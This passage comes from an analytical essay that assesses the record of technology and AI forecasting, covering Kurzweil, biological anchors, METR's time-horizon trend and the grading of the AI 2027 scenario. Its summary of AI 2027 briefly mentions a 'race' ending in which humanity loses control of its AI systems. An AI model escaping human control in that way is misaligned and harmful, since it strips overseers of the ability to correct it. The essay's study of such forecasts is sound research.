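The most direct evidence on forecasting methods comes from *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013). Fye and colleagues tested whether nine attributes of a forecast were related to its accuracy, and only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods gave the most accurate forecasts, but more of the experts' forecasts eventually came true. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen,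 and quantitative methods at predicting when.

Fye and colleagues compared forecasting methods that had been applied to different events. People tend to use quantitative methods on technologies with good historical data, and progress in those technologies may be easier to date with any method. Experts can also choose events that are easy to predict. The result is therefore a reason to combine quantitative methods with expert judgment, but not proof that either would keep its advantage on the events the other was used to forecast.

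According to Kott and Perconti, Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those 11 to 20 years ahead did. Fye and colleagues had excluded forecasts more than 20 years ahead as outliers.

Kott and Perconti present their 76% as far higher than this 14%, but the two figures measure different things. If a forecast made in 1995 says that some weapon will exist in 2020, the weapon has to appear between mid-2012 and mid-2027 for the forecast to count as correct under Fye and colleagues' rule. If the weapon appears in 2005, the forecast fails under that rule but is entirely true under Kott and Perconti's. This difference could matter a great deal, because Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to be too late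 as too early. Both results could be right if experts can often predict which technologies will exist but rarely when they will appear.

### Experts and models on the same costs

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared expert and model forecasts with actual costs in 2019 for six technologies: nuclear power, onshore wind, offshore wind, solar modules and two kinds of electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water. The expert forecasts came from elicitations in earlier years, in which researchers asked specialists for a central estimate and a range of likely values. Meng and colleagues produced the model forecasts from the same starting points, using Moore's and Wright's rules.

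The models' ranges captured the 2019 costs more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' central forecasts were closer. For 2030, experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models. This fits a wider pattern of actual values falling outside experts' ranges too often, which Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) describe in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*.

However, every method underestimated progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a structural change in the energy sector, driven by widespread policies and social and market forces. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, quotes the researchers' caution that they studied one period and a group of related technologies. Because the six energy technologies benefited from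 many of the same policies, they are much weaker evidence than six unrelated technologies would be.

Tsai and colleagues systematically reviewed research on extrapolation. From 5,498 search results, they kept 25 studies that tested a fitted trend on data left out of the fit. No method consistently performed best. The Gompertz curve, an asymmetrical S-curve, did better than the logistic curve at forecasting fuel cell patents, but worse than a method designed for short data series at forecasting the efficiency of organic light-emitting diodes.

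In at least four of the studies, the researchers had just developed the winning model, and journals probably receive few papers about new models that lose. Eight studies forecast numbers of patents or publications, which only loosely track how well a technology works. At least eight tested forecasts no more than five years ahead. The review is therefore better evidence for short-range extrapolation than for trusting any curve for decades.

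### Science-fiction writers and professional futurists

Karnofsky wanted to test people who had thought about the future but weren't famous for being right about it. He chose the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and asked the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions from their non-fiction. Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, and searched them for predictions. Karnofsky's results cover predictions at least 30 years ahead. Most had no clear date, so Arb usually assumed they looked as far ahead as the same writer's dated predictions did on average.

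| Writer | All predictions | About technology alone | Rated difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 right (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014. He was wrong that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky considers Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad. He concludes that the three were mediocre as a group but far from hopeless, and that forecasters who put in more work should do at least as well.

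Karnofsky had already argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, so he had a reason to want long-range forecasts to look credible. But he published the full list of predictions, and Arb offered readers $5 for each entry they got it to correct, which makes the result easier to trust. He admits that he has no benchmark for a good success rate.

Muehlhauser surveyed the evidence in 2019 and doubted that it could show much about how accurate long-range forecasts are. Many are too vague to check, and few include a probability. There is also usually no simple rival forecast to compare them with, which makes it hard to judge how difficult the task was. These problems equally weaken any argument from the same records that futurists are hopeless at forecasting.

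The programmer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict. He started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored those who had made enough specific predictions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was right 7% of the time, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Luu then looked for people with better records. He gave Steve Yegge, a software engineer, 4.5 out of 9 for predictions made in 2004, mostly about the next five to ten years. He also found internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s remarkably accurate about the internet, though their dates were too vague for him to score them.

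Luu concludes that good forecasters know their subject in detail and study their mistakes, while poor ones apply one or two big ideas to everything. This resembles Tetlock's distinction between foxes and hedgehogs. But Luu chose the successful forecasters from memory because he already thought they had done well, and he acknowledges this could bias the comparison. Yegge's predictions also covered a shorter period and a field he worked in.

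### Kurzweil's accelerating trend

Kurzweil's record is the closest thing to a long public test of forecasting from one big trend. In a 1999 book, he made predictions for 2009 and 2019, based largely on exponential growth in computing. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, organised independent assessments of both sets. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, which covers the 2009 predictions, Karnofsky counts about as many true or weakly true verdicts as false or weakly false.

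The predictions for 2019 did much worse. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) used 3,078 ratings from 34 volunteers, on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). According to Karnofsky's summary, 52% of the ratings were "false", and false or weakly false ratings outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one.

In *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, Luu objects to Karnofsky's reading that 12% of the predictions were true, because Armstrong's results didn't give the share of predictions that came true. When Luu averaged the ratings for each of the 105 predictions and rounded to the nearest grade, only three were "true" and 32 were "false". But averaging can hide clear majorities. If 20 of 30 volunteers rate a prediction 1 and ten rate it 5, the average is 2.3, which rounds to "weakly true". Averaging therefore lowers the share of predictions at both ends of the scale.

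These results count more against some kinds of trend forecast than others. Kurzweil expected the growth rate to keep rising, and applied this idea far beyond computing. In 2001 he wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and that within ten years they would gain more than a year annually. Luu puts the actual annual gain at the time at about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Extending the American trend would have predicted a gain of two years over the decade, a much better forecast than Kurzweil's.

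Kurzweil also had to guess what people would do with cheaper computing. He expected that by 2019 computers would be built from nanotubes and virtual reality would be realistic enough to stimulate the whole body. One grader of his earlier predictions commented that he had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. The record is strong evidence against assuming acceleration everywhere, but much weaker evidence against extrapolating the trend in one measured cost with a realistic error band, as Farmer and Lafond did in their hindcasts.

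### Which predictions survive to be scored

People remember successful predictions and forget most of the others. If 1,000 forecasters each made ten predictions by tossing a coin, about 11 would get nine or ten right, and anyone who studied only those 11 would find what looks like extraordinary skill.

The best protection against selection bias is to fix the list of forecasters or predictions without looking at the results. Kahn and Wiener's list is good in this respect because they closed it in 1967. Karnofsky chose his three writers for their fame in fiction, and Luu started with a list of futurists that other people had compiled. Kott and Perconti searched widely for forecasts about 2020, but one of their sources was a novel whose accuracy they call uncanny. They didn't compare the sources' scores, so readers can't easily tell how much the novel raised the average.

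None of these success rates counts technologies that forecasters failed to mention, so a forecaster who predicted only obvious developments could have a perfect record and still miss the important ones. Kott and Perconti consider such omissions as serious as false predictions, because a country could face an enemy with a weapon it never expected. They leave the problem to future research.

### Lenient judges and missing baselines

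The same predictions can get very different scores. An article that Luu cites counts 115 of Kurzweil's 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as off by only a year or two, for an accuracy of 86%. Luu checked the Wikipedia list behind that claim and got 7%. He gave Yegge 4.5 out of 9 on a strict reading, but would give him 7 to 8 for getting the general direction right.

Arb's percentages leave out predictions it considered ambiguous or near misses. If these count as failures, Asimov's overall success rate falls from 44% to 35%, Clarke's from 47% to 40% and Heinlein's from 32% to 28%. Asimov made ten difficult predictions about technology with definite dates, of which five were right, one was wrong and four were unclear. His success rate on these is 83% if the unclear predictions are left out and 50% if they count as failures.

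Even with strict judging, readers can't interpret a success rate without knowing how likely the predictions were to come true anyway. Kott and Perconti's study, for example, included a forecast of laser-guided tank munitions. The study accepted technology from any country, and Soviet tanks had been able to fire laser-guided missiles from their main guns since the 1980s. The original author may have meant something more specific, but the shortened version of his forecast was already true when he wrote it.

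The 81 forecasts also include near opposites. One was that lasers would not be available on ground or air platforms, and another was that an aircraft would carry a laser that could destroy other aircraft. Because including both almost guarantees one success, that success does not show whether forecasters as a group could tell which outcome was coming.

Arb tried to solve this problem by rating each prediction's difficulty from 1 to 5. Oddly, Clarke was right on 58% of his difficult predictions and only 45% of the rest, and Asimov's record shows a smaller difference in the same direction. With so few difficult predictions, this could be chance. But Arb's description of the highest grade begins with "prescient", so the scorers may have given high grades to predictions partly because they came true. Ruling this out would require difficulty ratings from people who don't know the outcomes.

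In a 1981 study of mental health care by Parente and Anderson-Parente, described by Kott and Perconti, forecasters expected nine developments to happen within 30 years and nine others not to. They were right about 13 of the 18. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well only about 5% of the time. This is modest evidence of skill, although a forecaster who assumed that dramatic changes take longer than 30 years might also have done well.

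### How many independent cases there are

Many of the predictions on these lists succeed or fail together. Better sensors and cheaper processors, for example, help engineers build drone swarms, guided mortar rounds and unmanned scout vehicles. Kott and Perconti nevertheless treat their 81 forecasts as independent in their significance test.

If the outcomes had a correlation of just 0.05 between every pair, the 81 forecasts would carry about as much information as 16 independent ones. The standard error of their 76% success rate would rise from 5 percentage points to 11. Distinguishing two reasonably good forecasters takes dozens of independent cases, so even a long list of forecasts may not be enough to tell which method is better.

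Information technology may also look more predictable than it is. Albright's review covers 1967 to 2000, Kott and Perconti's covers roughly 1991 to 2020, and chips improved enormously in both periods. The two studies therefore partly confirm the same long run of progress, and neither shows how well forecasters would have done if that run had ended in 1980.

### When a forecast becomes a target

Moore's law may have been accurate partly because the semiconductor industry adopted it as a target. By the 1990s, American chipmakers were publishing a joint roadmap of the advances they would need to keep pace with it, and an international roadmap followed. Gordon Moore said in 1996 that his law had become more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because everyone in the industry believed that a company that didn't keep pace would fall behind. Luu, who followed the international roadmap at the time,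 recalls that companies raced to beat it and for a while regularly did, so progress briefly looked faster than exponential.

A roadmap can speed up progress by coordinating investment. A company that makes chip-manufacturing equipment has to start work years before its customers need the machines, and it takes less risk if the whole industry is aiming for the same date. No one can observe how chips would have improved without the industry's roadmap, so its effect can't be measured directly. But chips had been improving exponentially for decades before the roadmap existed, so it can't have created the trend.

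A shared target couldn't remove physical limits. Luu points out that semiconductor engineers already expected the end of Dennard scaling, the rule that smaller transistors use proportionally less power, and knew that shrinking transistors would then increase speed much less than before. Kurzweil extended the curve without considering what had produced it.

Self-fulfilling forecasts make forecasting skill harder to measure. Suppose a weapon has a 30% chance of existing by some date, but 60% if a prominent forecast persuades the army to pay for it. An influential forecaster who predicted such weapons would then be right 60% of the time, even with no special insight. This may have happened to some degree with the forecasts for 2020, since Army officers produced some of them and a US Army intelligence officer wrote the novel. If so, the effect would be largest on the 89% figure, because continued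 research spending counts in a forecast's favour under that measure.

A warning can turn out wrong because people acted on it. If a forecast of a chip shortage leads companies to build more factories, there may be no shortage. The forecast would then score badly for accuracy even though it was useful.

### From falling costs to unprecedented events

Trend models have performed best on the costs of products that companies already sell. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* notes that new technologies often have too few installations to fit a curve. It describes a method that Sievert and colleagues developed in 2024, in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much it needs customising for each site. The researchers then use the cost records of similar technologies to estimate how fast the new technology's cost will fall.

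When Sievert and colleagues checked the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of actual costs. The method sensibly relies on experts for questions about the technology that they can judge reliably, and on past data for the rate of progress. But it depends on finding older technologies that are similar enough.

Choosing a growth model is also harder for a new technology. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of electrolysers, finds that defensible models can project materially different costs even with the same learning rate. The models differ, for instance, in whether they assume that manufacturers of one type of electrolyser learn from the production of another. Gambhir and colleagues (2021) add that learning rates can change as a technology matures, and that material shortages or physical limits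 can stop costs from falling as they did in the past.

Predicting when a machine will first do something new involves several more steps than forecasting the cost of its parts. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the cost of a key component keeps falling as forecast. If it does, there is a 60% chance that engineers can use the component to build the machine by the target date. If they build it, there is a 60% chance that it works well enough for people to use. The chance that all three happen is only about 32%, even though the cost forecast is very reliable.

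Lists like Kahn and Wiener's are more relevant to new inventions because they include many of them. But their results vary so much between fields that the choice of comparison matters as much as the average. A forecaster could give a new information technology a chance of 80% or more based on the best categories, or below 50% based on Kahn and Wiener's whole list.

### The missing direct comparison

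None of these studies compares a trend model with a weighted set of scenarios on the same questions. Fye and colleagues compare types of method, but use different forecasts for each type. Tsai and colleagues' review covers only extrapolation, so the studies it covers compare one curve or statistical model with another. *The Year 2000* contained alternative futures as well as the list of innovations, but Albright's panel rated only the list.

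*Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* notes that energy-system scenarios often fail to capture what happens, even when modellers try to make them realistic. This is a reason to doubt some scenario sets, but most sets don't assign probabilities that could be scored against outcomes.

Meng and colleagues come closest to a direct test, since they scored experts' and models' forecasts of the same costs. But experts who give a range for one cost haven't produced a set of scenarios, and they may not have considered how different policies would change that cost. A set of scenarios that included much stronger support for clean energy might have avoided the error that all the methods shared, but only if the forecasters had given that scenario enough weight beforehand.

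## How AI forecasts have done so far

Nobody can yet score a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2045. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses because it prevents anyone from checking whether AI forecasters are calibrated. But AGI forecasts also rest on claims about benchmarks, revenue, computing power and the pace of research, many of which can now be checked. A correct intermediate claim supports an early date for AGI only if people who expected a later date would have been less likely to make that claim.

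### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report on when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method, called biological anchors, compares the computing power needed to train such a system with what developers could afford.

Cotra first estimated how much computation training would require with the algorithms of 2020. She gave a 5% weight to the number of calculations a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, very roughly 10²⁴, and 10% to the number all animal brains together performed over evolution, about 10⁴¹. She gave a combined 65% to three estimates for training a neural network about as powerful as a brain, and 10% to one based on the size of the human genome. The remaining 10% covered the possibility that none of these would be enough.

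She then projected the largest affordable training run in each year from trends in chip prices, spending and algorithms. If anchor k has weight wₖ and an uncertain requirement Rₖ, and C(t) is the largest run in year t, adjusted for better algorithms, then

P(arrival by t) = Σ wₖ × P(Rₖ ≤ C(t)).

The forecast therefore combines a mixture of requirements with several trend models. Its median was around 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to about 2040, partly because she had adopted a less demanding definition of "transformative".

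One of the trends Cotra used was far too slow. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing power needed for a given result every two to three years. Researchers at OpenAI had measured a halving every 16 months in image recognition, and a later estimate, used by the OECD, put it at every eight months for 2012 to 2023. Over six years, the computing power needed falls about fivefold if it halves every 2.5 years, and about 500-fold if it halves every eight months.

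That error of two orders of magnitude made her forecast too late. But the childhood and evolution anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart, so most of the uncertainty is still about which anchor is right. Training GPT-4 took roughly 20 times as much compute as the childhood anchor and did not produce transformative AI. This is evidence against the childhood anchor taken at face value, but it is little evidence about the higher anchors.

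### METR's 2025 trend after a year

METR's trend allowed a more precise forecast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of about 60 minutes. If time horizons had kept doubling every 207 days, as Kwa and colleagues estimated, the best model would have reached about 3.2 hours by early February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated that model's horizon at about 12 hours, nearly four times the forecast.

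This calculation starts from one model's value instead of the fitted line. Kwa and colleagues' central date for month-long tasks, mid-2029, implies that the line was at about 2.6 hours in February 2026, so Opus 4.6 was about 15 months ahead of it. Their 80% interval for month-long tasks extended only about a year in either direction, even though that date was more than three years further away.

METR had also changed its tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon stayed at about an hour on the new suite, but GPT-5's rose by 55%. If the change raised Opus 4.6's horizon by as much, it would have been 7.7 hours on the old suite, still more than twice the forecast. Even the lower end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6, 5 hours, is above the forecast.

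METR's faster trend, fitted to the 2024 and 2025 models, did better. Its doubling time of about four months gives a horizon of roughly 7 hours for February 2026. It was reasonable for Kwa and colleagues to put little confidence in a fit to seven models, but they gave the faster pace too little weight in their main forecast, which is the drawback of extending one trend when another is plausible. The long-run trend was still much more accurate than assuming no progress, which would have left the predicted horizon at an hour.

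A single horizon may also hide large differences between tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* partly describes how a forecaster changed his mind about this. For software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, he expects a 50% horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026, but a 90% horizon of something more like hours or days. If he is right, judgments of how well METR's trend predicted progress will depend heavily on which tasks and success rate people choose.

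### AI 2027 as a single scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional company whose AI agents take over its programming early in 2027 and then its research. By the end of the year, the company has superintelligence. The story then splits into a "race" ending, in which humanity loses control of its AI systems, and a "slowdown" ending, in which people keep control.

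AI 2027 is unusual among scenarios because its stated goal was "predictive accuracy". The team based it on trends, war games and expert feedback. They wrote it one period at a time, then discarded the draft and started again. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote in their announcement that they also hoped the story would be close enough to reality to help people prepare.

Part of the appeal of AI 2027 came from Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, published in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes that scenario as almost entirely right. The exceptions it mentions include American limits on chip exports to China, which came in late 2022 instead of mid-2024 as forecast, and a wave of AI propaganda that did not appear. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, also co-wrote AI 2027, so this assessment is not independent. Forecasters who attract attention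 because of one success will often do less well the next time.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague claims are more likely to be true, but a specific story gives people something definite to examine, even if that exact story is unlikely. The AI 2027 team accepted this tradeoff. A log score for the whole scenario would not be useful, because the probability of every detail coming true is close to zero.

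### Why 2027

The timing came from Kokotajlo, whose median for AGI was 2027 when the team began writing. His median moved to 2028 before publication, but by then the draft was nearly finished and changing every date would have taken a lot of work. Lifland's median was about 2031, but he went along with 2027 because he thought it plausible and because Kokotajlo was leading the project.

Many readers of AI 2027 thought its team expected AGI by that year. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the website saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Both can be true, since a right-skewed forecast has a median later than its mode. Critics argued that choosing the most likely year instead of the median made the forecast sound more confident than it was, and that the public would dismiss the whole argument if 2027 passed without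 AGI. Lifland replied that the choice was fine as long as the date was between about the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors were open about it.

A more technical objection is that repeatedly choosing the most likely next step produces a date earlier than even the most likely overall date. Suppose a forecast has ten independent stages, and the length of each has a lognormal distribution with a median of three months and a σ of 0.8. The most likely length of each stage is about 1.6 months, so adding these up gives 16 months. But the most likely total is about three years, because a few stages will probably run long. This objection applies only partly to AI 2027, since its overall date came from Kokotajlo's median and not from adding up the steps.

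Some of the project's contributors disagreed with its dates. The forecasting company FutureSearch, which helped estimate when superhuman coders would arrive, recalls predicting that they would take about three times as long as the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected (FutureSearch, 2025). In *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025) explain that real experiments take weeks or months, that AI companies may put customers ahead of automating their own research, and that a slower pace would give governments more time to step in. These dissenting views covered much more of the uncertainty than the main story did.

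### The authors' own grading

In early 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland's team at the AI Futures Project checked the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each quantity a pace, which is actual progress divided by the progress the scenario described. A pace of 1 means progress is as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means it is half as fast.

| Measure | In AI 2027 | What happened | Pace |
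|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | About 0.2 |
| Leading company's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's value | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 0.44 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | A central path in the timelines model | Almost exactly on that path | 1.04 |
| Speed-up of AI software research | Growing through 2025 | About the level assumed at the start | 0.17 |

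Growth in computing power was mostly on schedule, although the largest single training runs may not have grown at all. Averaging across categories gave a pace of 58% to 66%, which the team summarised as 65%. Averaging across individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which would otherwise dominate. This choice is sensible, but it means the headline number depends partly on the method of averaging.

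The time horizon result depends on which prediction is compared with METR's data. The pace was 1.04 against a typical path from the timelines model and 0.66 against the graph the team publicised, which contained an error. The 1.04 is a better test of the model, but 0.66 is the fairer grade for what the team told the public, because readers in 2025 saw only the graph.

Most of AI 2027's descriptive predictions held up. AI agents that book trips or order food appeared on time and struggled to find regular users, while coding agents spread quickly. But the scenario had OpenBrain three to nine months ahead, and the leading American companies turned out to be at most about two months apart. Some of the correct predictions were easy to make. The team admits, for example, that companies were already training models to follow a written specification of good behaviour when the scenario came out.

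The team converted the pace into dates by stretching the rest of the timeline. An event in month m of the scenario, counted from April 2025, is now estimated for month m/0.65. Full automation of coding moves from the start of 2027 (month 21) to December 2027 (month 32), and superintelligence moves from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. The team then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the estimates to mid-2028 for full automation of coding and mid-2030 for superintelligence.

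Stretching the dates in AI 2027 assumes that one number can describe the whole delay. The early part of the scenario is about better agents and more revenue, and the later part is about AI systems speeding up their own development until progress becomes explosive. The early part could happen on schedule without the later part ever happening. The stretched dates are therefore useful only to someone who already accepts the later part.

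By August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, with 75% as a rough central figure. Some of the increase from 65% reflects very fast revenue growth. But the team had also dropped older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which were among the worst misses, so the two figures are not fully comparable.

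The same review found clear failures in the section on mid-2026. In the story, China's government merges its AI companies' work into one national effort, but nothing like that seems to have happened. OpenBrain's security can keep out criminal hackers, but the team doubted that real companies would meet that standard against current AI agents. The largest numerical error was in the forecast of how much the public would care about AI, although the team suspects that the survey it chose was a poor measure.

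### What outsiders made of it

The earliest outside grade was more favourable. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found in autumn 2025 that events were running about a month behind the scenario, with nearly all the developments set for August in place by the end of September. The scenario was only about six months old, so events had covered about five months of it in six, a pace of about 83%. At that pace, an event set for early 2027 would happen in the middle of that year.

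The newsletter Second Thoughts was more critical. It argued that the most important quantity in the forecast was the speed-up of AI research, which had the lowest grade, 17%. Kokotajlo replied that the grade exaggerated the problem. His team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping research in April 2025, but still thought the benefit had grown at about the expected rate.

For example, suppose forecasters expect AI to raise the speed of research from 1.25 to 1.5 times its normal pace in a year. They later decide that it really rose from 1.05 to 1.3, which is the same increase they expected. But measured from the old starting point of 1.25, research speed rose by only 0.05 instead of 0.25, so the grade is 20%. A single grade cannot show that the forecasters misjudged the starting speed but predicted the increase correctly.

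Second Thoughts also pointed out that people who expect explosive progress and those who expect a slower, messier transition make similar predictions for the years before very advanced AI. If so, the scenario's good results for 2025 have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Lifland thought this went too far and expected useful evidence to appear earlier, though he agreed it would need careful interpretation. Second Thoughts softened the claim in response, but the claim still seems largely right about 2025, since growing revenue and better coding agents fit both views.

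### How the dates moved away from 2027 and back

The authors changed both their forecasts and their milestones after publication, the forecasts several times, which makes the dates hard to compare. One milestone is an automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. A stronger milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which is reached when a company would rather rely on AI systems alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

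| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI in 2028 | Superhuman coder in 2030 |
| February 2026 | Full coding automation in 2029 | Full coding automation in the early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 | Automated coder, earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028 | Superhuman AI researcher in about 2030 |
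| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

The forecast dates first moved later, as progress in 2025 was slower than in the scenario. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of METR's shorter doubling time.

In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two ways of predicting an automated coder to the one based on time horizons. One extends the growth in how much AI speeds up programmers, and the other extends AI companies' revenue. In the first method, if the present speed-up is u, the quantity u − 1 doubles every d months and an automated coder needs a speed-up of U, the wait is

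d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's central values were a speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. These give 4.2 doublings, which would take 21 months and end in May 2028. The three methods gave similar dates, which the team found somewhat encouraging. But the methods are less independent than they look, because the same people chose the inputs for all three, and the team acknowledged that it might have been biased towards its existing views.

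On 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which they put five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4%.

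In the AI 2027 scenario, AI was speeding up software research by 1.9 times at the end of 2026. A 1.7-fold increase in total AI progress can still be ahead of that, because total progress also comes from more computing power. If software and computing power normally contributed half each and AI sped up only the software, a 1.7-fold increase in total progress would require software research to move 2.4 times as fast.

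The same quantity had received the lowest grade in February. This reversal could mean that AI's contribution grew enormously in nine months, or that one of the two estimates was badly wrong. Neither estimate is a firm basis for grading a forecast, because the February figure was an educated guess and the November one rests on evidence that Anthropic mostly redacted.

METR also stresses that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and is 1.4 times when models from all developers are included. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than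 its rivals' are.

Bayes' rule shows how far a report like this should move a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance to an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 or more, and thinks METR's finding is five times as likely if the speed-up is that large as if it is smaller. The 4% then rises to about 17%. Getting to 50% would take a likelihood ratio of 24 rather than 5. A larger change is reasonable if the forecaster concludes that the original 4% was a mistake. Lifland and colleagues listed possible errors in their model but reached no firm conclusion about which ones mattered.

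Their revised dates come from several methods. When they kept only the model runs that matched the 1.7 estimate, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Also requiring the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May 2026 gave later dates. Simpler extrapolations, of Anthropic's automation figures or its staff's estimates of their own productivity, mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so a delay caused by a government or company pause would not count as a miss.

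thezvi reports that METR's team also had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But not everyone shares the AI Futures Project's forecast of 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Naam argues that AI's performance on real work is falling further behind the AI 2027 scenario.

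An earlier and bolder forecast will be tested within months. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI", roughly a system that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at about 6%. Redwood's forecast will get a log score of −0.06 if the system doesn't arrive and −2.8 if it does. Either result would be better evidence about the two forecasts than another revision of anyone's median.

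### Panels, surveys and Metaculus

Forecasts that give probabilities are easier to score, and those from 2022 generally underestimated how fast AI would improve. That year, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts predicted, among other things, AI results on two mathematics tests and two tests of knowledge or reading. The institute later reported that superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, while experts had given them 24.6%.

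The clearest miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard by 2025. Leading systems did, according to Bengio and colleagues, which gives the superforecasters a log score of −3.8 and the experts −2.5. Four AI results are too few to rank the groups, especially since most of them resulted from the same improvements in language models. The institute also found no significant link between how accurate people were on short-term questions and how worried they were about AI in the long run.

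In 2025 the errors changed direction. At the end of 2024, the forecasting group Sage surveyed people on what AI would do in 2025. According to the AI Futures Project, respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, and the best result was 81%. They also expected AI companies' combined revenue to be about half the actual figure. Cotra, who answered the survey too, describes the same pattern on her blog Planned Obsolescence, with forecasts somewhat too high for benchmarks and far too low for revenue.

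These results therefore don't show that experts always underestimate AI. The 2022 forecasts came before ChatGPT, while respondents to Sage's survey had watched two years of rapid progress, and most followed the subject closely. Each group seems to have been influenced too much by the recent past or by its own expectations, but with only one round of each, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

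Better benchmark forecasts might still not improve forecasts of AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But two people can agree on the scores and disagree about AGI because only one of them thinks benchmarks measure progress towards it, and no benchmark result can settle that disagreement. Epoch AI gives this as a main difference between Lifland and the founders of the start-up Mechanize, who expect AGI later.

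Forecasts of AGI have mostly moved earlier over the past few years. In surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus forecast fell from about 50 years away to about five. It is doubtful that these methods are independent, since researchers, Metaculus users and modellers all follow the same news and read one another's forecasts. This weakens Sarma and colleagues' argument that the shared direction is a stronger signal because the methods are independent.

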